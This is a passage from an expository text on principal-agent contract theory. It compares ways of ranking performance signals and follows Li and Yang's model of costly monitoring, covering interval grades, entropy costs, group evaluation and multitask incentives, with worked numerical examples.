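| Four grades | 2.67 | 15.5 | 3.0 |
| Three grades (weak grades merged) | 2.67 | 17.8 | impossible |
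| Two grades (merged by direction) | 3.5 | 17.5 | 3.5 |

As Grossman and Hart's result implies, the four-grade report is never more expensive than the others. Which of the two coarser reports is cheaper depends on the worker's attitude to risk. If he is risk neutral, the firm should pay only after the strongest evidence. The three-grade report is then cheaper, because its "right" grade is four times as likely when it is true as when it is false, compared with 2.33 times in the two-grade report. A risk-averse worker gets less from a large bonus received 40% of the time than from a smaller one received 70% of the time, so the two-grade report is cheaper if the firm employs him.

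### More spread in the evidence

Blackwell's order leaves many pairs of signals unranked. In 1995, Son Ku Kim proposed a less demanding test for agency problems. It compares the distributions of the signals' z-values (or scores, if effort is continuous) when the agent makes the intended effort. One signal is at least as good as another if its z-values are a mean-preserving spread of the other's, meaning they have the same average but are more dispersed.

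For fixed multipliers ν and λ, the principal chooses the wage w in each category to maximise (ν + λz)u(w) − w. This expression is linear in z for each wage, so its maximum over wages is convex in z. Spreading out the z-values therefore never lowers the average of this maximum. The more dispersed signal is at least as good for every pair of multipliers, so its cheapest contract costs no more.

With square-root utility and a floor that doesn't bind, the cost of risk is c² divided by the variance of the z-values. For the agent with an outside option worth 6, the variance is 1 and c is 4, so the cost of risk is 16, as found earlier. For other utility functions, the variance alone doesn't determine the cost, but a mean-preserving spread of the z-values always lowers it or leaves it the same.

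Kim's test and Blackwell's order agree if the agent has only two effort levels, but they can differ if he has more. Suppose that hard work costs the agent 4.5, moderate work costs 0.5 and idling costs nothing, and the principal wants hard work. She can pay him either when a client signs or when his paperwork passes a check. The client signs with probability 0.8 after hard work, 0.4 after moderate work and 0.3 after idling. For the paperwork, the probabilities are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.05. Neither signal is a garbling of the other, because the client's decision better distinguishes hard work from moderate work, while the paperwork check is much better at detecting idling.

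The client's decision has z-values of 0.5 and −2 when measured against moderate work, while the paperwork has 0.375 and −1.5, with the same probabilities. The client's values are more spread out, so the client's decision ranks higher on Kim's test. With square-root utility and a floor of zero, basing pay on the client's decision costs 80 on average, compared with 142 for the paperwork.

This ranking depends on moderate work being the only alternative that tempts the agent. If hard work costs 8 and moderate work costs 4, the z-values don't change, but an agent paid according to the client's decision would now rather idle. Preventing this raises that contract's average cost to 205, while paying for paperwork still costs 142.

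Kim's test relies on the first-order approach, which assumes that a contract will work if it deters small departures from the intended effort. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* shows that Holmström's principle may also fail when this assumption does. Holmström later described a remedy that compares the data with what a weighted mixture of all the tempting alternative effort levels would produce.

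### Three orders for three kinds of problem

Xia looks for rankings that hold for any cost of effort and any effort the principal might want. In this model, pay affects the agent's choice only through his average utility from money in each true outcome, which in the example is a pair of numbers, one for left and one for right. With each report, the firm can create only some pairs, and a report that allows more pairs is at least as good. How many it allows depends on the payments the firm can make, so Xia defines three orders. In the table, v is the agent's utility from the wage after each signal, with utility set to zero at a wage of zero.

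| Order | Allowed values of v | What it ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Column space | Any | Which efforts the principal can induce at all |
| Conic span | Zero or more | Cost, for a risk-neutral agent with a wage floor |
| Zonotope | From 0 to 1 | Cost in all problems, whatever the agent's attitude to risk |

The column space gives no information about cost unless the agent is risk-neutral and has no wage floor. In that case, every feasible effort costs the first-best amount. All three reports in the example have the same column space, because each can create any pair of utilities. A report that did not depend on the outcome could create only pairs of equal utilities, so no costly effort would be feasible.

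The conic span explains the column of costs for a risk-neutral worker. The cheapest contract under the three-grade report pays him an average of 2/3 when the outcome is left and 8/3 when it is right. To match those averages with the two-grade report, the firm would have to fine him 5/6 whenever the report was "left", and the floor on pay rules out fines. The four-grade and three-grade reports have the same conic span, so the weak grades do not help a firm with a risk-neutral worker and no cap on pay.

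When payments have both a floor and a cap, the set of pairs is a shape called a zonotope. This shape matters for risk-averse agents because their utility is, in effect, limited in both directions. More money may eventually add almost nothing, and severe penalties would make them refuse the contract. The last column of the cost table shows the effect of a cap. With the three-grade report, a bonus of 6 after "right" separates the two outcomes by only 1.8, less than the 2 the worker requires, while the two-grade report can provide 2 with a bonus of 5. Neither report's zonotope contains the other's, so neither report is cheaper in every problem.

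If one report ranks above another in Blackwell's order, it also ranks above it in the zonotope order. A zonotope ranking implies the same ranking by conic span, which in turn implies it by column space, but the reverse need not hold at any step. The zonotope and Blackwell orders are the same when there are only two outcomes, but with more outcomes the zonotope order also ranks some pairs that Blackwell's leaves unranked. Blackwell's order has to cover decisions with many possible actions, while a principal chooses only one number, the wage, after each signal.

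Chen (2025) studied the zonotope order under the name "linear Blackwell order" in *Experiments in the Linear Convex Order*, which Xia describes as concurrent work. Without relying on the first-order approach, Chen showed that the order ranks costs when the agent can choose any probability distribution over outcomes. Xia's result also covers the usual models, in which the agent chooses from a limited range of efforts.

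### When extra information is useless or harmful

Frøystein Gjesdal showed in 1982 that even Blackwell's order can fail if effort changes the agent's attitude to risk. Suppose the principal has no information about effort. A wage of w is worth w/10 to an agent who works and √w to one who idles, and working lowers his utility by 2. He will work for a flat wage only if it is at least about 137. Paying him either 171 or nothing on a coin toss also gets him to work, at an average cost of about 85. This saves the principal more than a third of her wage bill, even though the coin carries no information about effort. The gamble makes idling less attractive because only an idle agent dislikes risk.

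Limits on the form of the contract can make an informative signal useless. Holmstrom notes that this may happen when pay has to be linear or follow a step function. Suppose sales equal effort plus luck, and luck varies more in some months than in others. If the principal knows which months are volatile, she should tie pay more closely to sales in the calm ones. But if pay must be a sum of fixed multiples of each signal, she can only add or subtract a fixed amount in volatile months. This would increase the agent's risk without giving him a reason to work, so she should ignore the signal about volatility.

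Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2021), in *When Is (Performance-Sensitive) Debt Optimal?*, find a similar effect in the financing of firms. Their manager is risk neutral, his pay can't be negative or exceed output, and the investors' share can't fall when output rises. The best contract is debt, under which investors take all output up to a threshold and the manager keeps the rest. A further signal can change only the threshold, so it is valuable only if it gives information about effort to someone who knows that output exceeded the threshold but not by how much. Proof that idleness caused output below the threshold is worthless, because the manager would receive nothing anyway.

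*How Should Performance Signals Affect Contracts?* (2021) studies a risk-averse manager who receives nothing if output falls below a threshold. Even a signal that he has done well can raise this threshold. For example, having few competitors suggests that he has done well, perhaps by driving rivals out with better products, but it also makes any given output easier to achieve. If the second effect is stronger, the threshold should be higher when there are few competitors.

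### What could justify coarse pay

In the standard model, merging categories can't lower the wage bill. Merging two categories leaves the bill unchanged if they have the same z-value or if the worker earns the floor wage in both. In Xia's example, the firm pays nothing after either of the left grades, so it can merge those two, going from four grades to three, without raising the wage bill. If the worker is risk neutral and his wage has no cap, the firm pays a bonus only for "strong right", and two categories are enough.

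In other cases, the explanation for coarse pay has to come from outside the model, and the most obvious one is monitoring cost. Holmstrom's principle applies to signals that are free to obtain and to write into a contract, and it doesn't measure how much they are worth. His proof shows that, under a mild continuity condition, splitting an informative signal into two categories is enough to improve on a contract that ignores it. The principal can save more on monitoring by investigating only when output is bad, or only at random, because the result is still informative. When data are plentiful, even a pass-or-fail contract may lose very little.

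The agent's preferences are another possible reason. The proofs assume that he cares only about the average utility of his wage, minus the cost of effort. If he also feels a loss whenever he receives less than he expected, each additional wage level can create another chance of disappointment, for which the principal has to compensate him.

The theory also assumes that the agent cannot change how effort affects the data. An agent who can manipulate the record may have more ways to exploit a detailed contract, although the agent could also manipulate it to reach a single cut-off.

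In the standard model, the agent chooses his effort once, before any performance data exist. If he can instead see the data as they accumulate, he may stop working once his bonus is either certain or out of reach. The principal may therefore prefer signals that give the agent less information while he works.

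## Which partition of performance data gives the cheapest incentives?

Li and Yang add a cost of sorting to the basic model, which gives the principal a reason to use coarse grades. She chooses the partition and the wages together so as to minimise

Σ P₁(A)w(A) + μH.

The sum is the average wage bill. H measures how fine the partition is and μ is the price of a unit of fineness, so μH is the monitoring cost. The contract must satisfy the incentive constraint, and no wage can be below zero. The partition may have at most K categories, where K is any whole number above one. This cap helps ensure that a cheapest contract exists. In Li and Yang's simulations, the best number of categories is typically below K even when μ is small.

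### The cost of sorting

Li and Yang assume that H depends only on the probabilities of the categories and that it rises whenever the principal splits a category in two.

The simplest measure of this kind is the number of grades, which personnel managers call the rating scale. Another is entropy, which comes from information theory:

H = −Σ P₁(A) log₂ P₁(A).

Entropy, measured in bits, is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to find out which category a record belongs to. Suppose half of all calls get an A, a quarter get a B, and an eighth each get a C or a D. Someone who asks "Is it an A?", then "Is it a B?", then "Is it a C?" needs one question half the time, two a quarter of the time and three otherwise, for an average of 1.75. With four equally common grades, the average is two. On this measure, a system with one common grade and a few rare ones is cheaper to run than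 one with the same number of equally common grades.

Li and Yang recommend using entropy to measure the cost of software that rates many calls by many similar agents, because the average workload then determines the cost. For a system that runs only a few times, they suggest using the worst-case workload, which is log₂ N bits for N grades and so depends only on the number of grades.

These are costs of processing data the firm already has. Recording equipment is a separate setup cost because it changes what the data contain. A firm could choose its equipment first and then apply the model to the data the equipment produces.

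### Intervals of z-values

Li and Yang prove that the categories in the cheapest contract can always be ranked so that the lowest pays the floor wage of zero and each one above it pays more than the last. They also prove that if a category contains two records with different z-values, it contains every record with a z-value between them. The categories are therefore intervals when the z-values cover a range without gaps and no single value has a positive probability, so the principal only has to choose cut points along that range.

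However long and varied a record is, she can reduce it to a single number and grade that. Suppose the data consist of a supervisor's report and a customer's review, which are independent of each other once effort is given. Their likelihood ratios multiply, so the z-value of the pair satisfies

1 − z = (1 − z₁)(1 − z₂).

A report with a z-value of 0.4 and a review with a z-value of −0.5 combine to give 1 − 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.1. A report of 0.1 with a review of 0 also gives 0.1, so both records should get the same grade.

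In *Optimal Incentive Contract with Costly and Flexible Monitoring*, an earlier version of the paper, Li and Yang (2016) use this result to explain why firms gather opinions from supervisors, colleagues and customers and then issue a single rating. Each source may add evidence about effort, but the principal can use them all without keeping them separate.

The earlier version also covers a principal who sees some data for free, such as the company's cash flow, before she sorts the rest. She can commit to a different partition for each cash-flow figure. If cash flow is independent of the other data given effort, and every cash-flow figure is at least slightly informative about effort, each partition again consists of intervals of z-values.

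### Why intervals are best

The proof has three steps. In the first, Li and Yang hold the partition fixed and find the cheapest wages. This gives the wage rule from the basic model, under which a category's wage depends only on its z-value.

Next, they show that no two categories in the cheapest contract pay the same wage. If two did, the principal could merge them and reduce the monitoring cost without changing the wage bill or the agent's incentives. Equal z-values would mean equal wages, so the z-values must all differ too. The probability-weighted average of the z-values is zero, so the lowest is negative and its category pays nothing. Every other category pays a positive wage and therefore has a positive z-value. A firm in this model should never distinguish between degrees of failure, because all of them would pay zero.

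The last step uses a swap. Suppose that some records in a low-wage category have a z-value of z′, and some records in a high-wage category have a lower z-value, z″. The principal takes a small set of each, both with probability ε under high effort, and exchanges them. Each category is as likely as before, so the monitoring cost stays the same. So does the average wage bill, if she leaves the wages alone. But the left side of the incentive constraint rises by

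ε(u_high − u_low)(z′ − z″),

where u_high and u_low are the agent's utilities from the two wages. The agent now has more incentive than he needs, so the principal can reduce a wage. The original contract was therefore not the cheapest.

A similar argument rules out gaps. Suppose a category contains records with low and high z-values, while some records with intermediate values are in another category. The principal could swap the intermediate records for some of the low ones or some of the high ones. The two swaps have opposite effects on incentives, so one of them must help.

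A swap also changes the z-values of the two categories, which changes the cheapest wages and λ. Li and Yang show that these adjustments are negligible when the swap is small. The wages were already the cheapest for the old partition, so a small change in them affects the total cost almost entirely through the incentive constraint. The saving is therefore approximately λ times the gain in incentives.

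### How much each grade saves

The theorem doesn't give the number of grades or the cut points. Li and Yang work these out for an agent with utility u(w) = √w, when z is equally likely to take any value from −1/2 to 1/2 under high effort and the monitoring cost depends only on the number of grades. For any partition, the lowest possible wage bill is then

c² / Σ P₁(A) max{0, z(A)}².

To place the cut points, consider a record on the border between two grades. Moving it up adds the difference between the two wages to the cost, and adds z times the difference between their utilities to the incentive constraint. With square-root utility, the cost and the benefit balance when the record's z-value is halfway between those of the two grades. (The lowest grade pays nothing, so its z-value counts as zero here.) All the grades above the lowest must therefore be equally wide, and the lowest must end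 half a width above zero. With N grades, the cut points are

(2n − 1)/(4N − 2), for n = 1, …, N − 1.

The wages and costs in this table are calculated from Li and Yang's formulas.

| Grades | Cut points | Wages, from lowest grade to highest | Average wage bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/6 | 0, 81c² | 27c² |
| 3 | 1/10, 3/10 | 0, 25c², 100c² | 25c² |
| 4 | 1/14, 3/14, 5/14 | 0, 12.25c², 49c², 110.25c² | 24.5c² |
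| Full data | none | 0 if z ≤ 0, then 576c²z², up to 144c² | 24c² |

The wage bill with N grades is c²(24 + 6/(N(N − 1))). A pass mark, which creates two grades, costs 12.5% more in wages than the full data, and three grades cost about 4% more. Most of the bill arises because the principal can't see effort. Even with the full data she pays 24c², whereas she would pay only c² if she could see effort.

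With two grades, the agent passes with probability 1/3 if he works and 2/9 if he doesn't. Records with z-values between 0 and 1/6 fail, although they are more likely under high effort than under low effort. If they passed as well, the principal could cut the bonus from 81c² to 64c², but she would pay it half the time instead of a third of the time, and the expected wage bill would rise from 27c² to 32c².

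Suppose that, under the same contract, the firm misclassifies 2% of its records by failing the 1% with z-values closest to 0.4 and passing the 1% with z-values closest to 0.1. The pass rate is still one third, but a pass is now weaker evidence of effort. The bonus therefore has to rise to about 85.6c², which raises the wage bill to about 28.5c². Swapping the two groups back would save about 1.5c².

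Coarser grades raise the principal's wage bill without making the agent better off, because the extra pay only compensates him for more risk. In this example, his average utility from pay is 3c whether the contract uses two, three or four grades or the full data.

If each grade costs μ, the principal should add a third grade when μ is below 2c², a fourth when it is below 0.5c² and a fifth when it is below 0.2c². The benefit of another grade is roughly inversely proportional to the cube of the number she already has. Ten grades are worthwhile only if μ is below about 0.017c².

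More burdensome work justifies finer grading because these limits rise with c². Weaker evidence also justifies finer grading. If z ranged only from −1/4 to 1/4, every wage bill in the table would be four times as large, and a third grade would save 8c² instead of 2c².

Li and Yang print a minus sign before the monitoring cost in this example, which would mean that the principal earned money by adding grades. The cost should be added, as it is in their general model. The mistake doesn't affect the cut points, because the monitoring cost is fixed for a given number of grades.

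### When the wage floor doesn't bind

In an appendix, Li and Yang replace the wage floor with a participation constraint and show that intervals of z-values are still best. The cut points can be quite different, however. As before, the cost of risk with square-root utility is c² divided by the variance of the z-values. If z is again equally likely to take any value from −1/2 to 1/2, this variance is largest when all the grades are equally wide. The cost of risk with N grades works out at 12c²/(1 − 1/N²):

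| Grades | Cut points | Cost of risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 16c² |
| 3 | −1/6, 1/6 | 13.5c² |
| 4 | −1/4, 0, 1/4 | 12.8c² |
| Full data | none | 12c² |

These figures apply if the agent's outside option is worth at least 5c, so that no wage in any row needs to fall below zero. With an outside option of exactly 5c, the first-best cost is 36c². A contract based on a pass mark costs 52c² in total, and one based on the full data costs 48c². The pass mark is now zero, and half the records pass. Separating poor records from very poor ones becomes useful because the principal can deduct pay for bad results.

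A related pattern appears in long-term employment, which Li and Yang left as an open question. In *Dynamic Contracting with Flexible Monitoring* (Dai, Wang and Yang, 2024), a principal divides limited monitoring capacity between looking for evidence that the agent worked and evidence that he didn't. When the agent expects little from the rest of the relationship, she looks only for evidence that he worked, which she uses as a basis for rewards. Once he expects more than a certain amount, she looks mainly for evidence that he didn't. This makes sense if an agent with little to lose is hard to punish, as he is in the one-period model when his wage is at the floor.

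### What cheaper processing changes

When processing becomes cheaper, the principal grades at least as finely as before and pays no more in wages. Li and Yang derive this from the fact that each contract is the cheapest at its own price. Suppose the cheapest contract at price μ has wage bill W and fineness H, and the cheapest at a higher price μ′ has wage bill W′ and fineness H′. Then

W + μH ≤ W′ + μH′ and W′ + μ′H′ ≤ W + μ′H.

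Adding the two inequalities gives (μ′ − μ)(H′ − H) ≤ 0, so H ≥ H′. The left inequality then implies W ≤ W′. The argument doesn't use any special property of H, so it would also hold for measures of fineness that depend on what the categories contain.

If H counts the grades, cheaper processing cannot reduce their number. Li and Yang cite surveys in which manufacturers with better information technology graded their staff more finely. If H is entropy, the proof shows only that cheaper processing cannot reduce the information the grades carry. In principle, a firm could get more information from fewer grades, since two equally common grades carry 1 bit, while three grades with probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 carry only about 0.57 bits.

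The entropy cost also changes the cut points, because the principal saves money when the grades are less equal in size. If each bit costs 10c² in the wage-floor example, the best pass rate with two grades falls from 33% to about 30%, and the bonus rises from 81c² to about 90c². A third grade becomes worthwhile when the price of a bit drops below about 4.8c².

The simulation in *Solving Dynamic Principal-Agent Problems with a Rationally Inattentive Principal* (2022) partly agrees with these results. Its principal has to pay for attention to her agents' output and effort, and doesn't know how able each agent is. When attention to output costs more, agents of different ability receive more similar wages, and wages are higher on average. The principal is worse off, as in Li and Yang's model, but the agents are better off because she would rather overpay the less able than underpay the more able.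 This benefit comes from uncertainty about ability, which Li and Yang leave out. When attention to effort costs more, the agents are worse off.

### Sharp cut-offs and random grades

So far, each record has belonged to exactly one category. The principal could also randomise the grade, so that a borderline record passes only some of the time. Li and Yang analyse this case with a cost proportional to mutual information, which measures how much the grade reveals about the record. Mutual information equals the entropy of the grade when grades are not random, and adding noise reduces it.

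Let qₙ(z) be the probability that a record with z-value z gets grade n, and πₙ the overall probability of that grade. Grade 1 is the lowest and pays nothing. In the cheapest contract,

log₂[qₙ(z)/q₁(z)] = log₂[πₙ/π₁] + [λu(wₙ)z − wₙ]/μ.

The right side rises with z, so better evidence steadily improves the odds of a higher grade, but no record is certain to get one. The grades therefore overlap, unlike the separate intervals in the main theorem. A lower μ makes the change from one grade to the next more abrupt.

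In the example with two grades and a cost of 10c² per bit, this formula implies that a record with a z-value of 0.1 passes about 3% of the time, one with 0.2 passes 56% of the time, and one with 0.3 passes 98% of the time. Wages and monitoring together cost about 35.4c², compared with 36.0c² for the best sharp pass mark. Blurring the pass mark saves money because records just above and below it are almost equally good evidence of effort, so it isn't worth paying much to tell them apart.

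The saving is less than 2% here, and Li and Yang give it up because ratings that depend on anything other than performance can lead to appeals, lawsuits and resignations.

### Costs that depend on what is sorted

A more questionable assumption is that the contents of the categories don't affect the cost. Taken literally, it implies that dividing calls by whether the customer's phone number is odd or even costs as much as dividing them into better and worse halves by z-value, because both produce two equally likely categories.

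Li and Yang defend the assumption by comparing a rating based on a supervisor's score alone with one based on a weighted average of supervisors' and customers' scores. If the same share of employees passes under both ratings, the two have the same monitoring cost in the model. They argue that a difference in cost would restrict the principal's choice for reasons unrelated to processing. This is reasonable if all the scores are already in a database, but less so if someone must read thousands of written comments to learn the customers' opinions.

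When the categories' contents affect the cost, the swap no longer works, because the new categories may be more expensive to produce than the old ones. Suppose a firm already has a list of call lengths. By length alone, it can pick out a third of its calls with an average z-value of 0.3, compared with 1/3 for the best third by z-value. Paying for the calls picked by length would raise wages from 27c² to 33.3c². The firm would never do this in Li and Yang's model. But if finding each call's z-value costs at least 6.4c² more than reading the list, the firm should grade by length, even though its categories would not be intervals of z-values.

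Other economists have proposed costs that depend on how hard things are to tell apart. Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018), in *The Cost of Information*, distinguish the effort of reading a newspaper from the expense of producing one. Entropy was developed for problems like the reader's, while they want to measure the publisher's cost. They assume that the costs of independent pieces of information add up, so that surveying 20 customers costs twice as much as surveying 10. They also assume that a survey with only a 50% chance of taking place costs half as much as a certain one. With a continuity condition, and the requirement that equally informative signals cost the same, this leads to the formula

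cost = Σ βᵢⱼ Σ pᵢ(s) log[pᵢ(s)/pⱼ(s)],

where pᵢ(s) is the probability of signal s in state i, the outer sum runs over all pairs of states, and βᵢⱼ measures how hard it is to tell state i from state j. Under this formula, a signal that reveals nothing about the state is free. If the state is the agent's effort, sorting by odd and even phone numbers therefore costs nothing, whereas under entropy it costs a full bit.

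The formula can't replace entropy in Li and Yang's model, where the principal sorts records. If each possible record is a state, a sharp cut-off rules some states out completely, which makes the cost infinite. In the 2022 version of their paper, Pomatto and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is incompatible with partitions. Li and Yang say that their own cost may be unsuitable for running experiments in general. Their theory is better suited to a firm deciding how to grade calls it has already recorded than to one deciding how many customers to survey.

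Entropy is also peculiar in that it depends on what people expect to happen. *Experimental Cost of Information* (Denti, Marinacci and Rustichini, 2022) shows that costs of this kind are often incompatible with a fixed cost for each experiment. In one example, taken from earlier work on bargaining, a buyer has to study a complicated offer to learn its price. If she is already certain of the price, no investigation can reduce her uncertainty, so the entropy cost of checking it is zero.

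The same problem would arise if a principal's monitoring cost depended on how much she learned about effort. She is already certain that the agent works, so monitoring would cost nothing. Li and Yang avoid this by basing the cost on the entropy of the grades, which remain uncertain even when effort is not. Their cost still varies with effort. In the example with a pass mark of 1/6, the entropy is about 0.92 bits if the agent works and 0.76 if he doesn't, although the same software would be rating the same number of calls. This doesn't affect the choice of contract, because the principal compares only contracts under which the agent works. A cost based on the number of grades would not vary with effort.

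### More than two effort levels

With two effort levels, the principal can calculate every record's z-value before she knows anything about wages or the cost of effort. With more levels, each record has a separate z-value for each alternative that might tempt the agent. Li and Yang show that, if the principal wants the most costly effort, the best categories are intervals of a weighted score,

Σ λₐzₐ,

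where zₐ compares the intended effort with alternative a, and λₐ is the price of deterring that alternative. An alternative that doesn't tempt the agent has a weight of zero. The weights depend on the whole contract, so the principal has to find them together with the wages and the cut points.

The weights can change which of two records is better. In the earlier example with hard work, moderate work and idling, the principal could base pay on either a client's decision or a paperwork check. Suppose she can now use both, and they are independent given effort.

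| Record | Probability after hard work | After moderate work | After idling | z against moderate work | z against idling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client signs, paperwork passes | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.015 | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| Client signs, paperwork fails | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.285 | −0.25 | −0.78 |
| Client declines, paperwork passes | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.035 | −0.88 | 0.78 |
| Client declines, paperwork fails | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.665 | −6.5 | −15.6 |

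If the agent gets a signature or produces good paperwork, but not both, the signature is better evidence that he did more than moderate work, while the paperwork is better evidence that he didn't idle. Good paperwork alone has a higher score than a signature alone if the weight on idling is more than 0.4 times the weight on moderate work.

This example keeps the square-root utility and the wage floor of zero but ignores the monitoring cost. At the original costs of effort, 4.5 for hard work and 0.5 for moderate work, the agent's only tempting alternative to hard work is moderate work. The cheapest contract needs only two categories. It pays about 83 when both results are good and nothing otherwise, for an average of 53.

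If hard work costs 8 and moderate work costs 4, the principal has to deter idling as well, and the weight on idling is about eight times the weight on moderate work. The cheapest contract now pays about 129 when both results are good and 51 when only the paperwork is good. A signature with bad paperwork still earns nothing, so the principal needs three categories. The average wage bill is about 91. The two jobs produce the same data at each level of effort, so a firm that used one rating system for both would overpay in at least one.

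## How are ratings drawn for several agents or several tasks?

A firm with two agents can grade each of them separately, or it can sort their combined record into categories and pay both according to the category. Li and Yang extend their model to cover this choice. Each combined record has two z-values. The first agent's, z₁, compares the record's probability when both agents work with its probability when only the second works, and z₂ does the same for the second agent. Each category sets a wage for each agent, and each agent has one incentive constraint, which applies when the other agent works.

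### Straight borders

Every record is a point on a graph with z₁ on one axis and z₂ on the other, so a partition divides the graph into regions. Suppose the principal moves a record from category j to category k. Per unit of probability, the change in incentives is worth

λ₁(u₁ₖ − u₁ⱼ)z₁ + λ₂(u₂ₖ − u₂ⱼ)z₂

to her, where u₁ₖ is the first agent's utility from his wage in category k, and λ₁ is the price of his incentives. The move also changes the wage bill and perhaps the monitoring cost, but by an amount that is the same for every record. The border between the two categories lies where the gain equals this fixed amount. Since the gain is linear in z₁ and z₂, the border is a straight line. The best categories are therefore convex polygons, the two-dimensional counterpart of the intervals in the single-agent model. Li and Yang note that finding the exact polygons is computationally hard.

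With only two categories, a single border separates them. Each agent's z-values average to zero over the two categories, so each agent has a positive z-value in exactly one of them and earns a bonus only there. If it is the same category for both agents, they are a team, and the border slopes downwards because a better record from one can make up for a worse one from the other. If the categories differ, the scheme is a tournament in which only one agent earns a bonus. The border then slopes upwards, because the better one agent does, the better the other must do to win.

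### Why separate ratings need four categories

Rating two agents separately requires at least four categories, even if each agent has only a pass mark: both pass, only the first passes, only the second passes, or neither passes. A team rating or a tournament needs only two categories. If each category is costly enough, the principal should therefore evaluate the agents as a group, even when their work is unrelated.

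We can see the trade-off by adding a second, identical agent to the single-agent example. Each agent has square-root utility, a wage floor of zero and an effort cost of c. Their z-values are independent and uniformly distributed between −1/2 and 1/2.

| Scheme | Categories | Who earns a bonus | Bonus | Total average wage bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate pass marks | 4 | Each agent with z of at least 1/6 | 81c² | 54c² |
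| Prize with a minimum standard | 3 | The agent with the higher z, if it is at least 0.17 | 111c² | 60.7c² |
| Team | 2 | Both agents, if z₁ + z₂ is at least 1/4 | 202c² each | 113.8c² |
| Tournament | 2 | The agent with the higher z | 144c² | 144c² |

The two-category schemes are expensive because they give weaker evidence about each agent. The average z-value of an agent who earns a bonus is 1/3 with separate pass marks, 1/4 in the team and 1/6 in the tournament. A team member can miss the bonus through a colleague's bad luck. In the tournament, the principal has to pay someone even when both records are poor.

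If each category costs μ, the team is cheaper than separate pass marks once μ exceeds about 30c². Li and Yang compare only these extremes, two categories against four or more, which understates the case for group evaluation. The prize with a minimum standard is cheaper than separate pass marks once μ exceeds 6.7c². The two schemes differ mainly when both agents do well, which happens about a tenth of the time, because the prize then rewards only the better one.

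If the monitoring cost depends on the number of categories, separate ratings quickly become expensive as the group grows. Ten agents with one pass mark each generate 1,024 categories in total, although the software only applies the same kind of test ten times. An entropy cost grows more slowly, because the entropies of independent ratings add up. It also lets the principal reduce the monitoring cost by making passes rare. In the example, a team becomes cheaper than separate pass marks only when a bit costs about 99c², and by then the best separate pass marks would fail almost nine agents in ten. Li and Yang prove that group evaluation is better at high monitoring costs when the cost is based on the number of categories, but for entropy they rely on a numerical solution.

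The team's bonus is just large enough to motivate an agent who expects his colleague to work. If he expects the colleague to idle, working raises his chance of the bonus only from about 15% to 21%. That increase is worth 0.81c to him, but working costs him c, so both agents idling is also an equilibrium. The principal would have to pay more to rule it out. The tournament doesn't have this problem, because working raises an agent's chance of winning by 1/12 whatever his rival does.

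### The older explanation: shared luck

Holmström (1982), Green and Stokey (1983) and Mookherjee (1984) had earlier given a different reason for evaluating agents together. In their models, one agent's results are informative about another's effort, for instance because the same market conditions affect both.

Suppose two salespeople work in a market that is equally likely to be good or bad. In a good market, each succeeds with probability 0.8 if he works and 0.6 if he doesn't. In a bad market, the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.2. A success has a z-value of 0.3 if the colleague also succeeded and 0.4 if the colleague failed, which suggests a bad market. With the same utility and wage floor as before, the principal should pay about 19c² for a shared success and 35c² for a lone one, instead of 25c² for any success. This lowers her average wage bill per salesperson from 15c² to 14.7c².

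Without the shared market, a success would have the same z-value whatever the colleague did, so by the informativeness principle, tying pay to the colleague's result would only add risk. Li and Yang accept this, and their principal never combines separate ratings with group pay when the agents' work is unrelated. She adopts group evaluation because it costs less to run, and she pays higher wages as a result. Li and Yang present this as a formal version of arguments for teams by Alchian and Demsetz (1972) and for tournaments by Lazear and Rosen (1981).

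Firms that use group pay to save on data processing should switch to individual ratings as processing gets cheaper. Cheaper processing gives firms no reason to abandon group pay if they use it because of shared luck.

*Robust Performance Evaluation of Independent and Identical Agents* (2024) lists several other reasons to reward people for their colleagues' success. Efforts may be complements in production, agents may help each other more, they have less reason to sabotage each other, and in a long relationship they can punish a colleague who shirks. These reasons favour teams over tournaments. The paper adds a reason that applies even when identical agents work independently, provided the principal doesn't know every action available to them. If the available actions were common knowledge, joint evaluation could not improve on independent evaluation.

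### One agent with two tasks

When one agent has several tasks, the principal has to decide how much each should count towards a single rating. Li and Yang's example is a cashier who has to scan items accurately and be warm to customers. The scanner records the first task, and customers' comments give evidence about the second. The cashier could neglect scanning, warmth or both, and each of these has its own price of deterrence: λ_S, λ_W and λ_B. If the two kinds of data are independent given effort, the weighted score from the single-agent theory becomes

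(λ_S + λ_B)z_S + (λ_W + λ_B)z_W − λ_B z_S z_W.

The ratio R = (λ_S + λ_B)/(λ_W + λ_B) is the weight on evidence about scanning relative to evidence about warmth. It is low when the cashier is mainly tempted to be cold. A task that nobody is tempted to neglect needs little weight, even if it is important to the business.

Better data about one task can therefore shift the weight to the other. Suppose the cashier earns a bonus only if the scanner record is clean and the customer's comment is friendly, and that effort on each task lowers her utility by 1 unit. Comments are friendly with probability 0.8 if she is warm and 0.6 if she is cold. Careful scanning gives a clean record with probability 0.8. With a poor scanner, careless scanning gives one with probability 0.7.

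Neglecting the scanning then lowers her chance of the bonus from 0.64 to 0.56, so the bonus must be worth at least 1/0.08 = 12.5 units of utility to deter it. Neglecting warmth lowers the chance to 0.48, and a bonus worth 6.25 units is enough to deter that. The scanning task therefore determines how large the bonus must be. If a better scanner gives a careless cashier a clean record only 40% of the time, the bonus needed for scanning falls to 3.1 units. Warmth now determines the size of the bonus, and further improvements in the scanner would save nothing under this scheme, so the principal should examine the customers' comments more closely.

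Li and Yang find the same pattern in a simulation where the principal chooses the best two-category partition. Each kind of data equals effort, 0 or 1, plus normally distributed noise. They fix the variance of the noise at 1 for warmth and vary it for scanning. The cashier's disutility is 0.2 from careful scanning, 0.3 from warmth and 0.5 from both, and her utility from a wage is u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.5w). As the scanner data become more precise, R falls, so the principal should move resources from analysing scanner data to analysing customer feedback.

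These parameters make the cashier hard to motivate, because no wage can give her a utility above 1. If the variance of the scanner data were above about 1.22, no rating system could induce her to do both tasks. The simulation therefore describes a firm near the limit of what pay can achieve, and Li and Yang condition their conclusion on the parameters being reasonable. R measures the weight on z-values, not on raw data. A given scanner reading is stronger evidence when the scanner is precise, so it can still change the rating a lot after R has fallen.

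### Weak incentives for what is easy to measure

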